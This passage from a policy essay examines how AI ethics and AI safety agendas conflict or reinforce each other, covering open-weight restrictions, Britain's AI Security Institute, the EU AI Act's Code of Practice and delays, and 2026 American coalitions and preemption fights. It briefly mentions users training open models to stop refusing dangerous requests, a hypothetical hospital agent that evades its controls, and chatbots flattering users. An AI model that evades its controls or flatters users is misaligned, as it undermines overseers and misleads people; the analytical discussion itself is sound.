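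A threshold based on victims misses the agent because, as far as investigators know, it didn't harm anyone. A threshold based on permissions misses the benefits program because the agency had authorised it to stop payments, though it stopped them for the wrong people. Requiring a report of every error would cover both cases, but an agency that makes a million decisions a year and gets 1% of them wrong would have to file 10,000 reports, and officials could easily overlook a report of the Medicare breach among them.

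Using two triggers also has a drawback, because a company that must report whatever it discovers has a reason not to look. The Illinois General Assembly's 72-hour reporting period begins when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. This stops a company from waiting for certainty, but it doesn't address a company that never reads its logs. The law would therefore also have to require operators to keep and check logs.

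One agenda could crowd out the other within the office. Harm reports would probably far outnumber control reports, so a single queue could delay the rare report about a dangerous agent. If most of the staff came from cybersecurity, they might instead leave the benefits cases until last. Giving each type of report its own staff and budget would reduce both problems, though it would make the shared office more expensive.

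## How a gain for one agenda can undo the other's progress

A reversal occurs when a gain for one agenda removes or weakens something the other had already won, or makes its problem worse. For example, a legislature might pass a frontier AI law with a clause that repeals an existing hiring law. This is more direct than crowding out. A longer legislative session might make room for a hiring bill that frontier work had crowded out, but it would not prevent a reversal, because the measure itself causes the damage.

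One agenda's loss can coincide with the other's gain without being caused by it. A new government may cut work on bias and expand work on weapons in the same week for unrelated reasons. Anyone who claims that one agenda's gain caused the other's loss has to show that the loss would probably not have happened otherwise. Often a third force, such as industry pressure or a change of government, explains the loss better. This distinction matters because two agendas hurt by a third party have a reason to defend each other.

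### Remedies that worsen the other problem

The best-known conflict of this kind concerns open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. *Our Research Agenda*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, explains why such models are hard to protect. Users can train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and they can study its internals to design attacks. The developer also can't recall copies already downloaded. Restricting release is therefore one of the few measures that would reliably keep a dangerous model from someone who wants help with a weapon.

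The same restriction can hurt people whom the present-focused agenda is meant to help. A rural clinic that runs an open-weight model on its own computer can keep patient records in the building and adapt the model to a local language. If it has to rent a closed model instead, a distant company sets the price and terms and can end the service. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote one paper's view that open-weight models are probably essential as protection against a company changing its strategy, and another's warning that open access to knowledge "may be colonial if the cost of access is too high".

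Of Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's fifteen themes, openness was the only one whose share of papers differed significantly between the modes of engagement. Many coexistence and bridging papers discussed misuse and the staged release of models, in which a developer first gives access to a few vetted users. Some bridging papers also raised the questions of who controls AI and who can afford it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that the main disagreement, over how much central control is justified, is now well described but still lacks technical answers.

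A broad ban on open-weight models would undo progress, because the ban itself would concentrate power and reduce access. A narrower rule that covers only models that fail a weapons test would not affect most clinics. Better technology could also reduce the conflict. The institute is studying whether developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data, or make a model unlearn it, before they release the weights, but it doesn't yet know whether a workable method exists. The two agendas also aren't entirely on opposite sides. Abusers have used AI to make sexual images of children, so some child safety groups may want restrictions that a digital rights group would oppose.

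Licensing raises a similar problem because its fixed costs are a greater burden for small companies. Suppose a government requires a licence for each advanced model, and the tests and paperwork cost $5 million. That is 0.05% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, and 25% for one that takes in $20 million. Large companies may therefore welcome a licence that keeps rivals out. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recommended a licensing agency to the US Senate in May 2023. Hugging Face argues in *EU AI Act*, its comments on a European code for AI developers, that the code's choice of risks would exclude smaller developers and researchers. Hugging Face hosts open models, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, but the arithmetic of fixed costs supports it.

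Exempting small companies from the heaviest duties, as the American frontier laws do, would remove most of that burden. But a small company can also release a dangerous model. A government could instead pay for the tests, which would protect competition while still having these models examined.

Monitoring computing power can reduce people's privacy. Training a frontier model takes so many chips that a government could learn of it from the companies that rent them out. If these companies report only customers who pass a very high threshold, few people lose any privacy. For example, a hospital that ran eight chips for 30 days, at 10¹⁵ operations per second each, would use about 2 × 10²² operations, or about one five-thousandth of the 10²⁶ that define a frontier model in the state laws. People lose more privacy if officials lower the threshold or inspect customers' data to find out what they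 are training. Officials may well want to do both, because a developer could split a large training run between several providers to avoid notice.

A present-focused gain can also harm the long-term agenda. A health ministry that promises AI in every clinic by a fixed date has a reason to shorten testing. DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025), a report by Britain's technology department on four research projects, describes a fault that a rushed rollout would probably have missed. A King's College London team studied a model on trial for predicting cardiac arrest in hospital patients. Using more than 10,000 patient records, the team found that the model did worse for people with short records, including younger patients and emergency admissions. The team then redesigned it so that its performance stayed stable across records of different lengths.

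That fault is a present harm, but haste also creates a long-term risk. Once thousands of clinics depend on an AI agent that can change records or order drugs, officials will struggle to switch it off if someone discovers that it evades its controls. Delay also harms patients who would have benefited from an imperfect tool. A staged rollout, which begins in a few hospitals and expands if tests go well, would preserve more of that benefit than a general delay.

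### Safeguards that interfere with each other

Two safeguards may each work alone but conflict when engineers combine them. In 2021, Laura Weidinger and colleagues reported bias against marginalized groups in toxic-speech filters. This bias can arise because training examples often contain insults that name a minority, so the filter learns to treat the name as a warning sign. It may then block a gay teenager's question about coming out. It may also block a harmless post in a dialect that the people who labelled the examples misread.

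Any test that reports only an average error rate can hide this disparity. In an invented example, a filter wrongly blocks 2% of harmless posts in standard English and 10% in a dialect that accounts for one post in 20. The overall rate is 2.4%, which looks acceptable, but users of the dialect have harmless posts blocked at five times the rate of everyone else. The conflict also falls partly within the present-focused agenda, since most campaigners against online abuse belong to it.

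The conflict between robust and private learning is mathematical. Training is private if it produces nearly the same model whether or not the data includes any one person's record. A model is robust if a small change to an input, such as a few altered pixels, doesn't change its answer.

In 2021, Badih Ghazi and colleagues proved that this conflict exists for a simple kind of model that sorts examples into two classes with a flat boundary. If there is a clear gap between the classes, a learning method that is only private or only robust can learn from a number of training examples that doesn't depend on how many features each example has. A method that is both private and robust needs more examples as the number of features grows. A hospital with a fixed number of records may therefore have to accept less accuracy, less privacy or less robustness. A method can still be both private and robust,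 and the proof doesn't automatically extend to large language models.

Such conflicts may be common. Among Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's 163 papers outside the disengaged group, between 63% and 74%, depending on the mode, discussed the idea that technical safeguards work only under certain conditions. Both fields contested or qualified this idea more often than any other theme. But authors contested a risk or remedy in only 1.4% (about 17) of the 1,254 positions that a language model recorded in these papers, and accepted one with conditions in 26%. Engineers can often meet such conditions. The Fairness Innovation Challenge report concludes that careful work on bias can improve fairness and performance together, so it is better to test for a conflict between two safeguards than to assume one.

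### What left the remit of Britain's AI institute

When a government changes an institution's purpose, the institution can lose part of its work. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, after the Bletchley summit. Ministers promised in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* that it would explore every risk from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed four likely subjects for the institute's first evaluations: misuse, effects on society, the security of AI systems, and loss of control.

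On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in a new Labour government, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The table compares the 2023 plan with the announcement and the research agenda that followed.

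| Subject | 2023 plan | After the change of name |
|---|---|---|
| Biased outputs and systemic discrimination | Early evaluations | No longer a focus |
| Privacy harms | Early evaluations | Not one of the six risk areas |
| Manipulation and persuasion | Early evaluations | Kept |
| Psychological effects | Early evaluations | Kept in part, including emotional bonds with chatbots |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Early evaluations | Kept |
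| Loss of control | Early evaluations | Kept |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse images | Not listed | New criminal misuse team |
| Disruption of the labour market | Not listed | Part of new work on society's resilience |

The present-focused agenda therefore lost a commitment to test for discrimination, and probably one on privacy, but gained work on crime and jobs. That work has continued, and in April 2026 the AI Security Institute published a study on making chatbots flatter their users less.

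It is less clear how much bias testing stopped, because the official documents give no staff numbers or budget for it. Kyle said in the announcement that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. Both statements fit badly with the 2023 plan, unless the institute had never done much of the bias work listed there. In that case, the government mostly dropped work it had promised rather than work already under way.

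In a letter ten days later, Kyle (2025) told Parliament's science committee that his department was already dealing with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance (checking that organisations adopt AI safely). But the challenge ended the following month. It had given just over £465,000 to four projects, and the department's report on it names no successor. All four projects found some bias in the systems they examined. In one, researchers gave language models CVs that differed only in the applicant's name. One model favoured women for a job in human resources and men for a job in software engineering.

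The government had already reorganised another body that did this work. The 2023 plan expected the institute's tests to build on research by several bodies, including the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. In January 2025 the centre's successor, the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, announced in *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025) that other government teams would absorb it. Some of its staff may have continued this work there. Britain's equality and data protection regulators also still work on AI, so the state did not abandon the problem, but it no longer had a specialist testing institute assigned to it.

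The long-term agenda did comparatively well. The institute kept its teams on autonomous systems, and Kyle ended his letter by warning that the models themselves might pose risks. Critics immediately objected to the change. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, was among those worried.

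But ministers gave economic growth and national security as their reasons for the decision, and none of the government's documents attributes it to people who fear catastrophe. Three days before the announcement, US Vice-President JD Vance had told the Paris summit that he was there to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Fortune (2025) noted that Kyle's remarks resembled recent calls for governments to be less averse to risk. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* connects the change to a wider turn towards defence.

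The institute's remit had also been growing before the change of government. The UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*, from May 2024, describes grants meant to broaden the remit to AI's effects on society, such as research on how to stop platforms spreading fake images. Ministers talked most about losing control of AI in those years, so the remit should have narrowed then if fear of catastrophe had been pushing out social harms. A change in the government's priorities is the better explanation.

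### How the EU ranked the risks in one law

A law can also cover both agendas and treat them unequally. The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A voluntary Code of Practice, written by independent experts in 2024 and 2025, describes one way to comply. Its successive drafts treated discrimination quite differently.

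| Version | Risks every signatory must assess | Discrimination and other rights |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Six, including large-scale discrimination | Discrimination on the main list |
| Second draft, December 2024 | A main list, with a second list of additional risks | Fundamental rights on the second list |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Four | On an optional list |
| Final Code, July 2025 | The same four | Signatories must consider them, but judge for themselves whether their model poses a systemic risk |

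The four compulsory risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* explains the drafters' likely reasoning. The Act connects systemic risk with "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A simple hiring program can discriminate, so discrimination doesn't seem to come from advanced capabilities the way expert help with a pathogen does.

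People who had negotiated the Act disagreed. In the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the Commission's vice-president for technology, they point out that the Commission can also classify a model as a systemic risk because of its impact and reach. They argue that the company must then assess risks to fundamental rights along with the other risks. CDT, a digital rights organisation, adds in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the Act's recitals list harmful bias, discrimination and loss of privacy among the risks.

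The negotiators have the better argument, because reach can turn an ordinary fault into a systemic one. If 1,000 employers use different hiring programs, an applicant whom one program wrongly rejects can apply elsewhere. If they all use products built on the same model, the same fault may lead every employer to reject her. The drafters were right that advanced capabilities don't cause this problem, but the Act doesn't clearly require a systemic risk to come from advanced capabilities.

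In 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), organisations that had taken part in the drafting objected that the third draft also made measures on child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images voluntary.

The final Code restored some of what the third draft had removed. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists fundamental rights among the types of risk that companies must consider when they look for systemic risks in their models. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies must always assess four specified risks, including loss of control, and are expected to identify others themselves. But a company can decide that its model poses no systemic risk of discrimination and then run no detailed tests for it. This means that the company that would have to pay for the tests first decides whether they are necessary.

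Of the institutional cases, this one comes closest to a gain for one agenda at the other's expense, since the compulsory list consists mostly of long-term concerns. It isn't a clear reversal, because the present-focused agenda lost its place in a draft while the Act itself stayed the same. Requiring companies to test for loss of control also didn't make it necessary to drop discrimination, since the first draft had included both. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) presents the third draft as more streamlined, which suggests that a wish for a shorter code played a part. Industry wasn't united in wanting the Code to focus on long-term risks, since Hugging Face wanted it to focus on more immediate ones.

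### The 2026 delay

A year later, the gap between the two halves of the AI Act widened. Its duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, credit, education and public benefits, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices a year after that. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, the Omnibus, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July, six days before the first deadline.

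The Omnibus left the schedule for general-purpose models largely unchanged. Their developers' duties had begun in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine them began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now penalise a company that ignores the danger of losing control of its model, while people rejected by hiring software must wait 16 months longer for the protections meant for them. They can still rely on equality and data protection law, but they would have to find evidence without the records that the Act will require.

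The long-term agenda's gain almost certainly didn't cause this delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause on both sets of duties, so they did not single out the high-risk ones. The Commission attributed the delay to the late arrival of technical standards that companies needed. General-purpose models already had a finished Code. This gap in readiness, along with pressure to reduce costs for business, probably explains much of why the two sets of duties were treated differently. The delay also affects some long-term concerns, because the high-risk category includes AI that helps to run critical infrastructure.

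Present-focused campaigners had gains as well as losses. The Omnibus bans AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images from December 2026, two of the harms the 5Rights letter had complained about. A ban is much stronger than an optional provision in a code.

### One signature against both agendas

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 put gains for both agendas in one document. It required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to report their safety test results to the government. It also directed agencies to issue guidance on discrimination by AI in hiring and tenant screening. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked the order along with dozens of other Biden orders.

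Both agendas lost ground here because the government changed, not because one gained at the other's expense. But combining them in one order may have affected what survived. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order, which it said hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. The second complaint was presumably more about the provisions on discrimination than the tests for weapons risks, but the repeal ended both.

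Separate orders would probably not have saved the work on discrimination, because Trump also revoked Biden's stand-alone orders on racial equity that day. A narrow order on dangerous models might have had a better chance of surviving. Biden had signed a separate cybersecurity order a few days before leaving office, and Trump amended it in June 2025 instead of revoking it. One comparison is weak evidence, but it suggests that combining the agendas hurt the long-term side more than the present-focused side.

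Some of the work survived in other forms. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute continued under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In April 2025 the White House budget office replaced Biden's rules on the government's use of AI, but kept requirements to test systems that significantly affect people's rights or safety. A president can issue or cancel an executive order quickly, while the EU needed its parliament and member governments to agree before it could postpone part of a statute. A statute can also do damage, for instance by preempting state laws as part of a bargain.

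### Checks for the person drafting the rule

A drafter can find many of these problems before a vote. The checks below take a few days at most, except for the third, which requires technical tests.

1. List what the other agenda already has, including budgets, staff, complaint procedures and start dates as well as laws. Then look for any clause in the draft that changes one of them. If nobody can point to such a clause, a later loss probably has another cause.
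2. Try the rule on a case from the other side. Someone restricting open-weight models can ask a clinic that uses one what it would use instead and what that would cost. Someone speeding up AI in hospitals can ask a researcher who studies loss of control what an agent could do with the permissions it would receive.
3. Test safeguards together in the finished system, and report the errors for each group.
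4. If work is to move to another body, check that this body has the money and staff to do it for longer than a few months. Kyle's letter pointed to a programme that had at most five weeks left.
5. Compare the strength of the duties. If companies must always assess one risk but may decide that another is irrelevant, require them to publish their reasons for leaving it out, and let a regulator order the test anyway.
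6. Compare the dates. If one set of duties depends on technical standards, decide in advance what will apply if the standards are late. A company could at least keep records and accept complaints from the original date.
7. Delete every clause that serves one agenda and see whether the rest still works. If it does, say in the text that a court or a later government can remove either part without cancelling the other.

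The fifth and seventh checks can conflict. Equal duties and shared dates make it harder to sacrifice one agenda quietly, but an attack on one half may then delay or destroy both. Drafters may therefore prefer parts that can survive alone if they expect a hostile government, or linked parts if they mainly distrust their partners.

Some reversals will appear only after a rule takes effect, so the law can set a date for a review, perhaps two years later, and specify the data that officials must collect for it. For a restriction on open-weight models, the data might be how many clinics and researchers lost access and how many dangerous models the restriction kept off the internet.

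## Coalitions that have joined the two agendas

In 2026, large numbers of American campaigners from both agendas began signing the same documents. Many of their allies, including churches, teachers and supporters of President Trump, had taken little part in the argument between AI ethics and AI safety. These coalitions test what such different groups can agree to ask for, and whether they stay together when someone offers one of them a separate deal.

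### Who wrote the Pro-Human AI Declaration

The broadest coalition formed around *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the 2023 pause letter, released on 4 March. In *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, an article in The Verge, Nguyen (2026) reports that about 90 people gathered in a New Orleans hotel that January without knowing who else was coming. Attendees told her that Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute, had invited them. Sam Altman and Elon Musk had endorsed the institute's 2017 principles for AI research, but this time the organisers deliberately invited nobody from the industry. Emilia Javorsky, a director at the institute, said that corporate interests tended to take over such events.

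In the institute's announcement, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), Chase Hardin writes that participants drafted the text at several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. Hardin doesn't say who paid for the meetings, but the institute may well have, since it convened them. It also planned to spend up to $8 million on a related advertising campaign in five states. The long-term side therefore had a good deal of influence over the coalition, although several partners have members and money of their own. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, helped with the draft and told Nguyen that her union and the institute had been on "parallel tracks" without knowing it.

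By November 2026, 908 people and 313 organisations had signed. The organisations include the teachers' federation, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the consumer group Public Citizen, the parents' group Parents RISE!, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, both signed. So did Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who have long warned about advanced AI, and Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the industry's present conduct. The signatories also include an industry figure, DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman.

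### What the 33 principles ask for

The declaration groups its principles under five themes: human control, concentration of power, the human experience, individual liberty and corporate accountability. The text contains 33 principles, though a news agency report in Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, gives the number as 34. The table sorts them by the agenda they would mainly serve. It counts a principle as useful to both if it offers a power or protection that supporters of both agendas want, or if it deals with a problem that does not clearly belong to either agenda, such as concentration of power.

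| Mainly serves | Number | Principles |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term agenda | 6 | Human Control Is Non-Negotiable; No Superintelligence Race; Off-Switch; No Reckless Architectures; Independent Oversight; Avoid Societal Lock-In |
| Present-focused agenda | 9 | Child Protection; Right to Grow; Pre-Deployment Safety Testing; Bot-or-Not Labeling; No Deceptive Identity; No Behavioral Addiction; Data Rights and Privacy; Psychological Privacy; AI Loyalty |
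| Both | 13 | Meaningful Human Control; Capability Honesty; No AI Monopolies; Shared Prosperity; No Corporate Welfare; Democratic Authority Over Major Transitions; Avoiding Enfeeblement; No Liability Shield; Developer Liability; Personal Liability; Independent Safety Standards; No Regulatory Capture; Failure Transparency |
| Neither clearly | 5 | Genuine Value Creation; Defense of Family and Community Bonds; No AI Personhood; Trustworthiness; Liberty |

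Some of these choices are debatable. Pre-Deployment Safety Testing covers only chatbots and lists harms such as suicidal thoughts and worsening mental illness, though its name sounds like a demand of the long-term agenda. Defense of Family and Community Bonds could count as present-focused because of AI companions, but it reads more like a statement of conservative values.

The overlap is greatest on accountability, where six of the seven principles would help both agendas. This fits the argument that the two kinds of harm have common causes. But only one principle in the document explicitly mentions a concern of each side. It calls for criminal penalties for executives responsible for prohibited systems aimed at children or for systems that cause catastrophic harm. Most of the others either cover both in general terms or clearly belong to one side.

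The biggest omission is that none of the 33 principles mentions discrimination or bias, though biased decisions about jobs, loans and policing were the present-focused agenda's main subject for years. Hardin and Nguyen don't explain the omission in their public accounts. A plausible reason is that American conservatives and progressives disagree about what counts as discrimination, so any wording would have lost signatures. The principles also leave out energy use and copyright. They include a general wish for AI's benefits to reach people broadly, but nothing that would bring a diagnostic tool to a poor clinic.

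The long-term side also made concessions. The word "extinction" doesn't appear in the declaration, and no principle covers a person using AI to make a biological weapon. The declaration would prohibit superintelligence until it has strong public support and there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. This wording suits both people who want superintelligence eventually and people who never want it, because the second group can expect the conditions never to be met. The two groups would disagree if scientists announced a consensus.

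### What a signature commits people to

The Future of Life Institute's copy of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) requires very little commitment from signatories. It states that they "agree with the spirit" of the principles, and only the institute signed the preamble, which warns of a "race to replace" human beings. Someone can therefore sign while rejecting the preamble and disliking the wording of several principles.

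At least one partner, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, wanted more than *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* contained and attached its own statement. The institute is linked to the largest American union federation but signed separately from it. Its statement adds eight demands, including stronger collective bargaining, copyright protection, and protection of workers' civil rights. The institute also rejects the idea that AI adoption is inevitable. Attaching a statement is a sensible way for a partner to join without dropping its own priorities, but it leaves the clearest demand about discrimination in a supplement that the other signatories haven't endorsed.

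The signatories' reasons differ widely. In the institute's announcement, Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies accuses Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project" to supplant people and their families. The campaign group Ekō invites the public to sign through a petition page also called *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), where it blames billionaires such as Musk and Altman and complains about energy and healthcare bills.

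The signatories support one text for different reasons, as one would expect of an incompletely theorized agreement. But Stix and Maas wanted agreements on particular practices. A few principles come close, since labelling AI-generated content and refusing AI systems legal personhood are fairly definite measures. No principle names a test, a threshold or an enforcer, however, so the declaration as a whole is an agreement on values. Signatories agree that "AI monopolies" must be avoided, for example, but one could want to break up large companies and another only to block future mergers.

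The statement can still be useful. Weingarten called the alliance a "key demanding coalition" and said it had to start with a statement of principles. Her union could have pressed for child safety alone, but she thought lawmakers would be more nervous if other unions, religious groups and people from the opposing party joined in. The text may have to be broad for such different groups to support it.

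### Support, critics and results

Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's *War Room* programme, told Nguyen he was surprised by how quickly people in New Orleans agreed, and 94% of those attending approved even the least popular principle. That figure is weaker evidence of agreement than it appears, because the institute chose the guests and approving a principle committed them to nothing. Allen also recalled agreement that AI alone should not control lethal weapons. The final text bars AI systems only from controlling weapons of mass destruction, so on at least one point it is narrower or vaguer than the agreement he recalled.

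The public also seems to like the principles. In a poll of 1,004 likely voters published with the declaration, 80% chose keeping humans in charge, with strong oversight, and 10% chose fast, lightly regulated AI. Support was similar for protecting children from manipulative AI (73%) and for banning superintelligence until it is proven safe (69%). But when Trippenbach and colleagues made respondents choose, messages about extinction did much worse than messages about children, so people may support both causes and still act on only one.

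According to Dawn, major figures in Silicon Valley and the White House describe the institute's work as "AI doomerism" that would slow innovation and help China. This criticism applies mainly to the ban on superintelligence and hardly at all to the principles on chatbots and children, which may be one advantage of putting both in the same document.

So far the declaration's visible results are signatures, polling and publicity. Nguyen pointed out that the institute, as a charity, can't campaign for candidates. A smaller project from the same month is arguably a better example of joint work. On 9 March, Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, directed state agencies to work with the institute on a training course for crisis counsellors and a statewide form for reporting harm from AI companion apps. The declaration was only five days old, so it probably didn't cause this. In the project, an organisation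 founded to prevent extreme risks helps officials support people who are already being hurt, and the reports could later show whether it worked.

### A joint organisation that lasted a month

Keeping people in one organisation has proved harder than getting their signatures. Humans First, whose organiser Alex McCoy argued that AI safety needs allies, held a meeting in a New York church in March 2026. Allen represented the Trump-supporting right, and one of the organisers was Jeremy Ornstein, who became known through the left-wing climate group Sunrise Movement. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* reported that half an hour into the meeting, David Sacks, one of the White House's main AI policymakers, called the group "a censorship power play" on social media.

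A month later, Humans First became an organisation of "grassroots conservatives" led by Amy Kremer, who had helped organise the rally in Washington on 6 January 2021. In the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), Kremer says the joint version was a good idea in theory, but that left and right use different language and work in completely different ways. The article suggests the group may also have changed because Republicans then held the White House and both chambers of Congress, which gave a conservative group a better chance of being heard.

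Humans First also faced questions about its funding. It grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 extinction statement, and its early funding came from Open Philanthropy, a large funder associated with effective altruism. Some Trump allies therefore wondered whether it was a false grassroots campaign that hid its backers. Kremer replied that the group had become independent before she joined and had taken no money from Dustin Moskovitz, the billionaire behind Open Philanthropy. These accounts could both be true, since a group can start with a donor's money and later become independent. Leicht had warned that opponents would use a group's funding to dismiss it in this way.

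The demand continued after the split. On 18 May, more than 60 Trump supporters, including Bannon, signed a Humans First letter asking the president to examine and approve the most powerful AI models before release. This demand belongs to the long-term agenda, but Kremer said she had become involved because of stories about chatbots manipulating children and AI helping adults commit crimes or take their own lives. Her case suggests that worry about present harms can lead someone to support frontier regulation, although one leader's account can't show how often that happens among members. Her case also supports Leicht's preference for separate groups that each speak to one constituency, because conservatives who would distrust a mixed organisation can ask for the same measure through one of their own.

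People from opposite sides can appear at the same event without working for the same organization. *Scoop* (Curi, 2026), an Axios report, announced a "pro-human" AI event in September with Bannon and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders, along with Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone.

### Other alliances

The Pro-Human AI Coalition has a more permanent structure than the declaration, with a chief executive and more than 50 member organisations on four continents. Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, also co-founded the coalition. Its members include the AI Whistleblowers Initiative, the Center for AI and Digital Policy and Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative. They plan to coordinate policy work, run campaigns, cooperate with countries other than the United States and China, increase demand for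 better AI products, and build AI systems that are "safe, open, and fair".

This alliance is for continuing work, and its members can agree on particular measures later. They may have trouble with the word "open", because the two agendas often conflict over open-weight models. The steering committee consists of the research institute Mila, the Future of Life Institute, Omidyar, Project Liberty and Ergo Impact. It includes no union or parents' group, so the people most affected by today's products have less say in strategy than they might expect from the alliance's name.

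The Alliance for a Better Future has a narrower membership and aim. This conservative coalition launched in March 2026 with a video of parents whose children had come to harm after using chatbots, and it campaigns mainly for children, workers and creators. Fox News reported that it expected to spend at least $10 million that year. Its policy council includes the Heritage Foundation, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation and the Institute for Family Studies, which also signed the declaration. None of the coalition's published aims is specifically about losing control of AI, so it is a present-focused alliance rather than a joint one. But it also wants to stop technology companies from eliminating state AI laws, which include the frontier laws the long-term agenda relies on.

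Two groups put demands to American politicians shortly before the November elections. *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reported on 7 October that Guardrails Action had threatened "active, mobilized opposition" to politicians who wouldn't commit to safety regulation. The declaration's demands carry no such consequence. Two weeks later a youth-led safety group published four goals, which *Youth-led AI safety group demands protections for young users* (Gold, 2026) summarises as preventing catastrophic risk, letting states pass their own laws, protecting people from digital fakes, and designing AI to help and protect its users. The first goal serves the long-term agenda, the second serves both agendas, and the last two mainly serve the present-focused one.

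### The fight over state laws

The coalition has faced its hardest test over state laws. A national law or order can preempt these laws, which means it stops states from making or enforcing their own rules on the same matter. Preemption threatens both agendas in the United States because Congress has passed no general AI law, and states have written most of the rules on frontier developers, children's chatbots and automated decisions.

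In the summer of 2025, Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill. Shortly before the vote, Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for children's online safety and artists' rights over their own likeness, but Blackburn then withdrew her support. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The margin doesn't show how much influence any one group had, and some senators may have wanted to protect their states' powers. But the failed compromise had already introduced the main bargain of the next eighteen months, which was to keep child protections while overriding other state AI rules.

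The administration then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force solely to challenge those laws. The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" laws. It directed officials to exempt child safety laws from the preemption they would propose to Congress. The White House published that proposal on 20 March 2026, as a framework combining a "minimally burdensome" national standard with measures to protect children.

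Many child safety advocates didn't accept the offer. According to Gorge News Center, they thought the framework's measures for children were too weak, and the Alliance for a Better Future said it would keep fighting for both state and national protections. They also had reason to doubt the administration's exception for children, because the White House had tried at least twice to stop state bills with child safety rules, in Utah and Florida.

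Utah's HB 286 combined the two agendas in one bill. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that it would have required large frontier developers to publish a safety plan. They would also have needed a child protection plan for any chatbot with a million monthly users that minors could foreseeably reach. A Utah House committee passed the bill without dissent. In February the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the Senate. The child protection rules failed along with the frontier safety rules, much as both parts of Biden's executive order fell together. But combining them made it politically awkward for the White House to attack the frontier rules, since it was also attacking a child safety bill. The bill's Republican author, Doug Fiefia, defeated a sitting senator in a primary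 that June with 69.5% of the vote. Voters had other reasons to choose between them, but opposing the White House on AI clearly didn't ruin his career.

### Two bargains

The proposals in Congress offered different things to different members of the coalition. The table shows what each federal step would have done to state rules.

| Proposal | State rules on frontier developers | State rules protecting children | Position by December 2026 |
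|---|---|---|---|
| Senate moratorium, 2025 | Ten-year freeze | Frozen where they regulate AI; late compromise would have spared some | Removed by 99 votes to 1 |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Give way to a light national standard | Some federal protection for children | Not law |
| House draft, June 2026 | Three-year freeze, with federal audits twice a year | Legislators feared courts would strike some down | Replaced by a narrower bill |
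| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | No new duties on risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports | Kept | Under revision |
| Revised outline, November 2026 | Stronger state rules survive | Stronger state rules survive | Full text not released |

In their June draft, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan made their main offer to the long-term side. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the 269-page draft would have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind and frozen state laws on AI development. Labour unions and consumer advocates objected, and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. The long-term side wasn't satisfied either, and a safety group complained in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that the draft did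 too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Later that month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze, warning that the technology industry would use it in court to strike down state measures.

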